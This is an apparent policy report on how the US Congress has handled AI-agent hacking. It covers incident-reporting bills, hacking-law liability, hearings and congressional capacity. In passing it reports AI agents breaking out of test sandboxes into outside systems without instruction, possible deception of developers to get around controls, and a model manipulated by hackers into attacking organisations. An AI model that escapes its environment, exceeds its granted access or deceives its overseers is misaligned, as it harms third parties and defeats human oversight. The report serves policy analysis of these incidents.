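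The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that this official would write the detailed regulations, receive incident reports, and license the organisations that check the largest developers. The bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This would give the department a clearer legal basis than the export rules it used against Anthropic in June.

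The bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a separate violation.

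Large developers would also have to send the Under Secretary summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could be useful after the July cases, which happened in tests rather than in products on sale.

Congress would see little of this information. From 2028 the Under Secretary would send it an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the individual incident reports. A congressional committee could request or subpoena a particular report from the Commerce Department, but it would first have to suspect that an incident had occurred.

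*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. Under the bill, any member of the public could report an incident, including a developer's employees, but the developer could still fire employees who did. This is a serious gap because a company can overlook a break-in, as Anthropic did for months with the April one, and an employee who notices it may be the only person able to tell the government.

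### Whether the reporting duty would have covered the 2025 campaign

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. As written, the bill would almost certainly not have required Anthropic to report the Claude Code campaign, even if the model was powerful enough to be covered.

| What a developer would have to report | The 2025 campaign | The July 2026 disclosures |
|---|---|---|
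| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or stealing them | No. The hackers used Claude through ordinary accounts | No known sign of this |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control of the model | Probably not. Claude was following its users' directions | Probably in OpenAI's case; arguable in Anthropic's |
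| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls | No. People deceived the model | Possibly in OpenAI's case |

Only the harm requirement leaves much room for argument. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The bill counts intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that stolen trade secrets qualify. But the hackers got into only a handful of organisations, and nobody has published evidence of losses on that scale. Anthropic also could hardly have estimated the value of the stolen data within 72 hours.

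The bill also lists what the model must have been doing for an incident to count. One item is a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The Chinese operators approved Claude's break-ins and chose what to steal, so the campaign is less likely to count under this item. Another item is help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available. This also fits the campaign poorly, because the group mostly used common open-source tools.

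"Loss of control" is harder to apply because the bill does not define it. The more natural reading is that a model escapes its developer's control, and Anthropic could still ban the hackers' accounts. A regulator could nevertheless argue that Anthropic lost control of Claude when the hackers tricked it into attacking other organisations. The phrase fits the Hugging Face case much better. Even there, OpenAI could dispute whether the part on deception applies, because it excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour and requires signs of a greater catastrophic risk.

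The definition resembles the one in California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would replace that law and similar ones in New York and Illinois. Rep. Obernolte's office says the aim is a uniform national standard, but that standard would have the same gap for misuse.

Congress could fill the gap by adding a category for users who direct a model to break into other organisations' systems. The category would need a threshold, perhaps a confirmed break-in or a suspected link to a foreign government, so that developers would not have to report every customer who asks for help with hacking. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to report during its ten-day investigation in September 2025, and Congress would not have had to wonder whether the company had told the government.

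### Why intent matters in the federal hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant accessed a computer without permission or went beyond the access they had. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

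The law works well enough when people misuse AI agents. The Chinese hackers knew they did not have their targets' permission, and using an AI agent for most of the work would be no defence if the United States caught them. In the July cases, however, the agents broke in without anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic telling them to, and prosecutors would have to show that a person or company had the necessary knowledge.

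Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI would read like an indictment complete with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A company can be criminally liable for what employees do on its behalf, partly because courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. The law has no established equivalent for AI agents.

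Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, told Johnson he would not use current law to bring charges in these cases. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, thought prosecutors might have an argument. He said that after several incidents, developers can no longer claim they don't know their agents might break into systems.

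Kajunju's argument is stronger for future cases than for those in July. Anthropic's first break-in happened in April, before either company had disclosed anything. Even now, knowing that an agent might break into some computer is different from knowing that it is breaking into a particular one. Ignoring a known danger is usually called recklessness, so a law that punishes recklessness would fit Kajunju's argument better than one that requires knowledge or intent.

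Civil cases may be easier to bring. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raised the question of liability under the federal law within days of Anthropic's disclosure. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law instead. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and is not seeking money, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

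### Senator Hawley's proposal

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to change the federal law. He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, which held a hearing on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses, including Ohm and the heads of two organisations that test AI models, but nobody from an AI developer. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only five days before the hearing.

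Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make some users and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. Hawley said of developers, "If you break it, you pay for it." Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes the bill as covering users who deploy an agent recklessly and companies that design one recklessly. In 葉's more detailed account, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

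Murphy, who had called for AI regulation on the day Anthropic disclosed the 2025 campaign, said that executives could go to prison if their products caused damage.

The bill addresses the problem of intent. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they would struggle to claim ignorance of it. Most cases would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. As 葉 describes it, the bill could also have applied to the 2025 campaign, because a developer's duty to prevent hacking might include hacking by its customers. Prosecutors could then have examined whether Anthropic should have connected the Chinese group's accounts sooner.

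But the threat of prison could also make companies less willing to disclose break-ins. Anthropic published its 2025 report voluntarily, and under Hawley's bill such a report might become evidence against its executives. Ohm told the senators that no current law required developers to report that an enemy had exploited their models. Pairing the bill with such a requirement would reduce the problem, because staying silent would also be illegal.

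Bailey said hacking laws should be neutral about technology, and he doubted that changing this one to cover AI agents would help. A broader rule against recklessly releasing any software that breaks into computers might answer his concern, but it could also apply to security researchers whose tools escape by accident.

Hawley had little support from the other Republicans at the hearing, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked about laws on incident reporting. Rick Scott, also of Florida, stressed competition with China, as did Joni Ernst, who had signed the Senate letter about the Claude campaign. The day before, at the White House, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said there was growing understanding that voluntary promises would not be enough.

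### The House Oversight hearing of 2 December

Two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on the question on 2 December, according to the committee's hearing notice, *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026). The four witnesses quoted in news reports came from two policy groups, a security institute and the security company Palo Alto Networks. None worked for a frontier AI developer or a federal agency.

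Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit group, argued for "mandatory guardrails". He wanted developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents to federal regulators, and let independent evaluators check their safeguards. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said developers who had left gaps in their own systems could not blame models that were "too strong or unpredictable to control", according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

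Mandatory testing would not by itself have prevented the July break-ins, which happened during tests of this kind. More testing could even give agents more chances to escape. Congress would also have to require secure test environments and close monitoring. Plummer's request that outside evaluators be able to check safeguards inside the companies comes closer to this, if the checks cover the tests themselves.

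A reporting duty has a similar limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period would begin only when a developer learned enough to suspect an incident, so Anthropic could not have reported the April break-in before discovering it. Once it had, the company would still have had to tell a federal official about the case, whether or not it wanted to publish it.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He mentioned laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He also worried that a regulation that took two or three years to develop would be out of date by the time it took effect.

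Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the fullest case for using current law. He rejected the idea that the agents had simply gone out of control. "People designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives," he said, and the law could require them to take reasonable care. Chilson and METR, which tests frontier models, both said the break-ins happened partly because developers had deliberately lowered their safeguards for the tests.

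Chilson wanted the FTC to use its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate how developers secure their systems. Ohm had also named this power in September, along with state laws on negligence and other civil wrongs. These laws do not require proof that anyone meant to break into a computer, so they avoid the main weakness of the hacking law.

Chilson and Frost agreed that people at the companies were responsible. They differed on whether Congress should set specific duties in advance or rely on agencies and courts to decide afterwards what reasonable care required. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson was open to a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm.

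Burlison's question already had at least two answers. The hacking law's requirements on knowledge and intent make it a poor fit for intrusions caused by AI agents, and no general federal law requires developers to report such intrusions. The reporting gap is harder for Chilson's approach to fill because the FTC can investigate only what it knows about, and the companies made both July disclosures voluntarily.

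His worry about slow regulation is reasonable, but the FRONTIER Act would partly address it by requiring the Under Secretary to review the rules for developers' safety plans at least once a year. But the law itself would define a reportable incident, so Congress would have to act again to correct that definition.

Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the 2022 law that would make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents was still not in operation. Without it, he said, the government might learn of attacks only "in some soda straw way". Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks wanted defenders to use more AI because people alone could no longer keep up with the data. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested that private organisations might have to lead.

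### The SAFE AI Act and the Democrats' plans for January

In November, Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require AI companies to publish safety plans and follow them, with civil penalties for violations. Companies would also have to disclose how they use AI to conduct AI research autonomously, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers on safety and security.

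Much of this overlaps with the FRONTIER Act, though the disclosure of automated research would go further. Johnson's description of the outline does not mention a duty to report particular incidents. The full text will determine whether the SAFE AI Act would cover a case like the 2025 campaign.

At the December hearing, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules when the next Congress begins in January 2027. They said they would examine the cybersecurity of companies that test models with advanced hacking abilities, including the sandboxes and outside test environments that failed in 2026. Johnson and White report no list of companies and no date for the first hearing.

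A Democratic committee chair could subpoena the logs that Casar could only request. At an earlier meeting on AI, Frost said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to put common-sense safeguards in place, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Several other bills addressed parts of the same problem, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the week of OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed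 this year* (2026), an article posted by his office.

Moran had proposed a separate reporting duty in the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill. In October, Trahan announced a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill could help a company such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test and had no contract covering the test.

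| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Safety plans, audits and incident reports to a new Commerce official | Before two House committees; no known vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Federal power to order a model shut down or slowed | Introduced in July; no known vote |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Reports from some developers to the Commerce Secretary | Introduced; no known vote |
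| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents | Introduced by 1 October; no known vote |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D) | Easier lawsuits against developers by third parties | Announced in October; no known vote |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Enforceable safety plans and disclosure of automated AI research | Outline only |

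LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee also responsible for part of it. Edward Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the Hawley–Murphy bill had been introduced.

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee scheduled another hearing for 10 December, on AI, encryption and the country's readiness for a major incident. The witness list in the committee's *Not If, But When* again includes no frontier AI developer or federal official.

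## Congress's capacity to oversee AI agents

By early December 2026, Congress had held at least four hearings on AI and hacking since Anthropic's disclosure. Members had also written to Anthropic, OpenAI and much of the executive branch. But no federal law yet required AI developers to report misuse of their products or break-ins by their agents.

Slow procedures, poor information, too few experts, divided authority and weak follow-up could each explain part of this record. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiring engineers would do little to help a committee that does not ask for documents.

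### Speed

| Event | Date | Days from the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic detects the campaign | Mid-September 2025 | About 60 before |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 13 November 2025 | 0 |
| House chairmen write to Amodei | 26 November 2025 | 13 |
| Hassan and Ernst write to Cairncross | 2 December 2025 | 19 |
| House subcommittees hold their hearing | 17 December 2025 | 34 |
| Obernolte and Trahan release a draft bill with a reporting duty | 4 June 2026 | 203 |
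| Moran introduces the AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June 2026 | 224 |
| Obernolte introduces the FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | 252 |

Congress held a hearing quickly. The longest delay in 2025 was Anthropic's. The company took about two months to go public, and roughly seven weeks of that came after its ten-day investigation had ended. It presumably needed some of those weeks to warn victims and write the report. But members of Congress could do nothing about the campaign before Anthropic disclosed it on 13 November, unless someone told them privately.

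Legislation took much longer. The earliest bill known to include a reporting requirement for AI developers is Moran's, which the House lists as introduced on 25 June 2026, more than six months after the hearing. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model far more capable at hacking than the one the Chinese group had used.

The disclosure may not have prompted Rep. Nathaniel Moran's bill. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* cites AI systems that can change their own behaviour, evade human oversight and speed up their own development. Those concerns fit the worries of 2026 better than they fit a spying campaign run by people.

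Members of Congress moved faster in July 2026. On the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed two days later. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's sponsors had also shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours.

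This is some evidence that Congress can keep up, but the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were quick largely because they already had a draft. Introducing a bill is also easier than passing one, and none of these bills had become law by early December.

### Sources of information

Congress learned of the 2025 campaign because Anthropic chose to publish a report. Federal agencies were the obvious second source, and could answer a committee's questions or give a classified briefing.

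Public records show no briefing to Congress about the campaign. One may well have taken place, since intelligence briefings often stay secret. The closed sessions that reporters learned about, in spring 2026, were mainly about newer models.

Congress's own researchers also relied on Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a short brief for members updated in February 2026, bases its account of the campaign largely on the company's report and notes in one sentence that some researchers doubted it. The brief also wrongly says that the hackers targeted the code behind Claude, probably because the analysts misunderstood the product name Claude Code. Seven weeks earlier, Graham had told the House under oath that nobody had compromised Claude's code.

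The analysts suggested that Congress consider whether to require developers to let CAISI test their models and whether to expand the 2015 information-sharing law. They did not mention a requirement to report misuse. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that the research service updated the brief again in July.

In the Hugging Face case, Congress could check OpenAI's account against the victim's. Tech Policy Press reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed who was responsible five days later, and Hugging Face then published its own technical timeline. None of the organisations attacked in 2025 is known to have come forward, so Congress had no similar account to compare with Anthropic's report.

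A reporting system could make such comparisons routine. Under the 2022 law on critical infrastructure, the victim of an attack will report it to CISA. But the victim may not know that an AI agent was involved, while the developer may know this but little about the damage. An agency that received reports from both could combine them.

Moran's bill would give developers seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

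If the Claude Code campaign had qualified, a few members of Congress could have heard about it by around 24 September 2025, seven weeks before the public did. It might not have, because the Commerce Department would set the thresholds later. The first report would have been incomplete, because it would have been due before Anthropic finished investigating.

Even so, a lack of information does not excuse the simple questions that members left unasked in December.

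### Technical expertise

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain technology to legislators. A board of legislators from both parties oversaw the office, which wrote about 750 reports for committee leaders. It closed in 1995 after Republicans led by Newt Gingrich cut its funding as part of a push for smaller government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* puts its final budget at $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has argued for reviving the office, thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million.

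The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over part of this work. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) records that its science and technology team had 49 staff in 2019 and projects 175 for 2025. Transformer puts the team at more than 100, so by either figure it has at least doubled. By its own assessment, GAO has "substantially closed" the gaps in scientific support that outside reviewers found in 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but could not fully replace the old office.

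The rest of GAO has been shrinking. In her budget testimony, *Fiscal Year 2027*, acting head Orice Williams Brown (2026) requested funding for 3,210 full-time positions, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Congress had kept the agency's main appropriation flat while its costs rose.

The then head of GAO warned in a letter quoted by MeriTalk that a 2025 House spending proposal would force the agency to dismiss at least 2,200 people, or 63 percent of its workforce. Congress did not adopt that cut. The FRONTIER Act would add to GAO's work by requiring an annual report on whether the organisations that audit AI developers remain independent of them.

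Committees have lost staff over a longer period. On the same day as the December hearing, Noveck (2025) told another House panel that committee staffs were about 40 percent smaller than in 1980. The R Street Institute's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* gives a figure of 33 percent since 1994. Technology became a much bigger part of the work over the same period.

Congressional aides saw a gap in their access to expertise well before AI agents existed. In a 2016 survey cited in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023), 81 percent of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

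Companies fill some of the gap with briefings, which can be useful. The House Homeland Security Committee could hardly have judged Mythos without seeing it. But a company decides what to demonstrate, and an aide with little technical knowledge may not notice what the company has left out. According to Transformer, Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment's last budget, adjusted for inflation.

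Fellowships such as TechCongress place technologists in members' offices, although critics complain that some of these programmes have ties to the industry. Kosar thinks they do some good but asked why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself.

Some recent funding requests are meant to help Congress use AI in its own work. The Library of Congress wants $5.4 million for an AI platform to help the Congressional Research Service analyse legislative data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, testified that they feel behind and unsure which AI tools they may use. She proposed a new office for technology and capacity in Congress. Better tools could free up time for oversight, but using a chatbot to write memos does not teach aides how to question developers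 about their safeguards.

The shortage of experts probably mattered less in 2025 than one might expect from these numbers. GAO offers lawmakers advice in as little as 24 hours, including help preparing for hearings, and gave 90 such consultations in 2024. The House chairmen had three weeks between their letters and the hearing. They may have asked GAO for help, but nothing in the hearing record indicates that they did. A committee could also have asked GAO to audit how federal agencies handled Anthropic's warning, though no such audit is known. That work would have required ordinary auditing skills more than knowledge of AI.

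Expertise mattered more for harder questions, such as what the figure of 80 to 90 percent measured, and again in August 2026, when Casar's group asked Anthropic whether its models' written reasoning was good evidence of what they believed. Whoever drafted that question knew the research, so some offices can get expert help. A member on a committee with few technical staff may still have to depend on the witnesses.

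A revived Office of Technology Assessment would have been too slow for the December hearing. Germany, which kept its equivalent office, was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT's launch. A study of AI agents on the same schedule would have reached Congress in May 2026, just before members introduced the first reporting bills. Members could have learned from it that a definition based on deaths and billion-dollar losses would miss a case like the one in 2025.

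### Divided authority and the missing subpoena

The House Homeland Security Committee, which examined the campaign, has no formal role in the main bill on reporting, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two other committees. Homeland Security members who questioned Graham about detection can offer advice, but they can amend the bill in committee only if they also sit on one of those two.

Overlapping committees have some advantages, however. When the Homeland Security Committee left a subject alone, another committee could take it up. The Foreign Affairs Committee questioned a Commerce official about the June export controls, and the Oversight Committee took up the break-ins by AI agents. A single technology committee would know the subject better, but if its chair were friendly to the industry, members of other committees would have fewer ways to pursue an inquiry the chair opposed.

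The absence of a subpoena in 2025 is not necessarily a failure, since Anthropic is not known to have refused any request from the committee. Garbarino could have asked for the account records confidentially and kept a subpoena in reserve.

The argument for subpoenas is stronger in the 2026 cases, because Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation and Casar could only ask for Anthropic's logs. OpenAI's complaint about short notice was fair, but a later date would have solved this. No committee is known to have subpoenaed either company over the break-ins. Subpoenas could make companies less willing to disclose such cases voluntarily, but that would matter less if the law required them to report these cases.

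### Answers obtained and published

Members of Congress sent five main sets of written questions to companies and officials between December 2025 and August 2026. Of the 51 questions in those sets, only seven are known to have received published written answers.

| Questions | Number | Published written answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Hassan and Ernst to the National Cyber Director, December 2025 | 6 | None |
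| Walkinshaw to the four witnesses, after the December hearing | 7 | 7 |
| Four House members to the Commerce Secretary, June 2026 | 12 | None, though an official addressed some points at a hearing |
| Five senators to six officials, August 2026 | 9 | None |
| Casar and 21 other House Democrats to Anthropic, August 2026 | 17 | None |
| Total | 51 | 7 |

All seven answers went to Walkinshaw, who had not asked about the campaign. Some of the other letters may have received private replies. A classified answer to Hassan and Ernst would have been proper and could have helped them judge whether to write a bill, but other members, outside researchers and possible victims could not have used it. The senators could have published the unclassified parts or at least announced that they had received a reply.

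A letter can also influence policy without a reply, as the Latta letter may have done. But an unanswered letter does very little to help Congress find out what happened in a particular incident.

Ogles seemed to understand the danger at the end of the December hearing. He told the witnesses he wanted a working group outside Congress that would report back to it, with members of both parties taking part, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript. Without continuing conversations, he said, promises to share information were "all platitudes". No report from such a group is known.

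The same committee followed through better on Chinese models in American products than on the Claude Code campaign. It treated the use of Chinese models as a matter for investigation from the start, but responded to the campaign with a hearing.

### How SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline led to a reporting law

Congress had faced a similar problem in December 2020, when officials learned of a foreign spying campaign from a private company that had chosen to disclose it, as they did in 2025. The security company FireEye revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose products many federal agencies used. The US government later blamed Russia. In May 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline on the East Coast.

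These attacks raised concerns about relying on voluntary reports, and Congress responded by passing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine added urgency. President Biden signed the law on 15 March 2022, about 15 months after the SolarWinds disclosure and 10 months after the pipeline attack.

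| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| FireEye reveals the SolarWinds campaign | December 2020 |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | May 2021 |
| Reporting law signed | March 2022 |
| CISA publishes its proposed rule | April 2024 |
| Deadline for the final rule, which CISA missed | October 2025 |
| Final rule goes to the White House for review | 1 October 2026 |
| Rule still under review | 10 November 2026 |

By this standard, Congress was not yet late on AI in early December 2026. To meet it, Congress would have to pass a reporting law by mid-February 2027, 15 months after Anthropic's disclosure. But the current bills expire in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them and get them passed very quickly.

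The years after March 2022 are a worse precedent. The law gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the legal alert *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). Many companies and other groups asked for a narrower rule with less paperwork. In spring 2026, a lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed meetings about the rule. That July, CISA expected to finish in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), but the agency missed that target too.

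*CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 10 November, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA had just improved its online reporting form, but private companies could still choose whether to fill it in. Nearly six years after SolarWinds, the reporting duty that Congress created in response, through CIRCIA, had not taken effect. If an AI reporting law passed in February 2027 and took as long as CIRCIA to carry out, developers would send their first mandatory reports no earlier than late 2031.

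A reporting rule for AI should be easier to write. The 2022 law covers large parts of many industries, from hospitals to power companies, and CISA has to decide which organisations count and which incidents are serious enough to report. There are far fewer developers of frontier models, and each already knows it is one. Congress could also write the deadline and the definition of an incident into the law, so that the duty to report begins on a fixed date even if an agency hasn't finished its rule.

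The FRONTIER Act includes both the deadline and the definition. It also gives the new Commerce official 180 days for each of three sets of rules, on safety plans, outside auditors and changes to models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Moran's bill would instead let the Commerce Department choose the models and set the thresholds, which is closer to the approach that has taken so long with the 2022 law. That approach would be easier to update but could start much later.

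### The dispute over what Congress needs

Morgan Plummer and other supporters of new rules want the law to require developers to report serious incidents. The 2025 campaign gives them a good argument, since Congress still does not know when the government heard about it. Scholars of Congress such as Kosar would add more technical staff, which could have improved the questions at the hearing. A reporting duty would have made the bigger difference in this case, because it could have alerted the government to the campaign before Anthropic decided to publish.

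Eric Burlison doubts that a rule written over two or three years would still make sense when it took effect. The 2022 law took even longer, but its basic requirement to tell the government about a major break-in within 72 hours is as sensible in 2026 as it was in 2022, even though hackers' tools have changed enormously. Burlison's objection applies better to detailed technical requirements, such as a list of safeguards every model must have, because those could be outdated within months.

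Neil Chilson wants agencies to enforce existing laws. This could start at once and would avoid a long fight over definitions. According to Johnson, Chilson also called for more congressional oversight, so his approach too needs a Congress capable of checking what, if anything, the Federal Trade Commission has investigated.

Congress also needs capable agencies. CISA, which does not enforce consumer law, is one of the offices that would help other agencies understand a break-in. Axios reported in November 2025 that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce that year. Congress controls the agency's budget and could restore some of those jobs without settling how to regulate AI. CISA will also need people to read the reports when the 2022 incident-reporting law finally takes effect.
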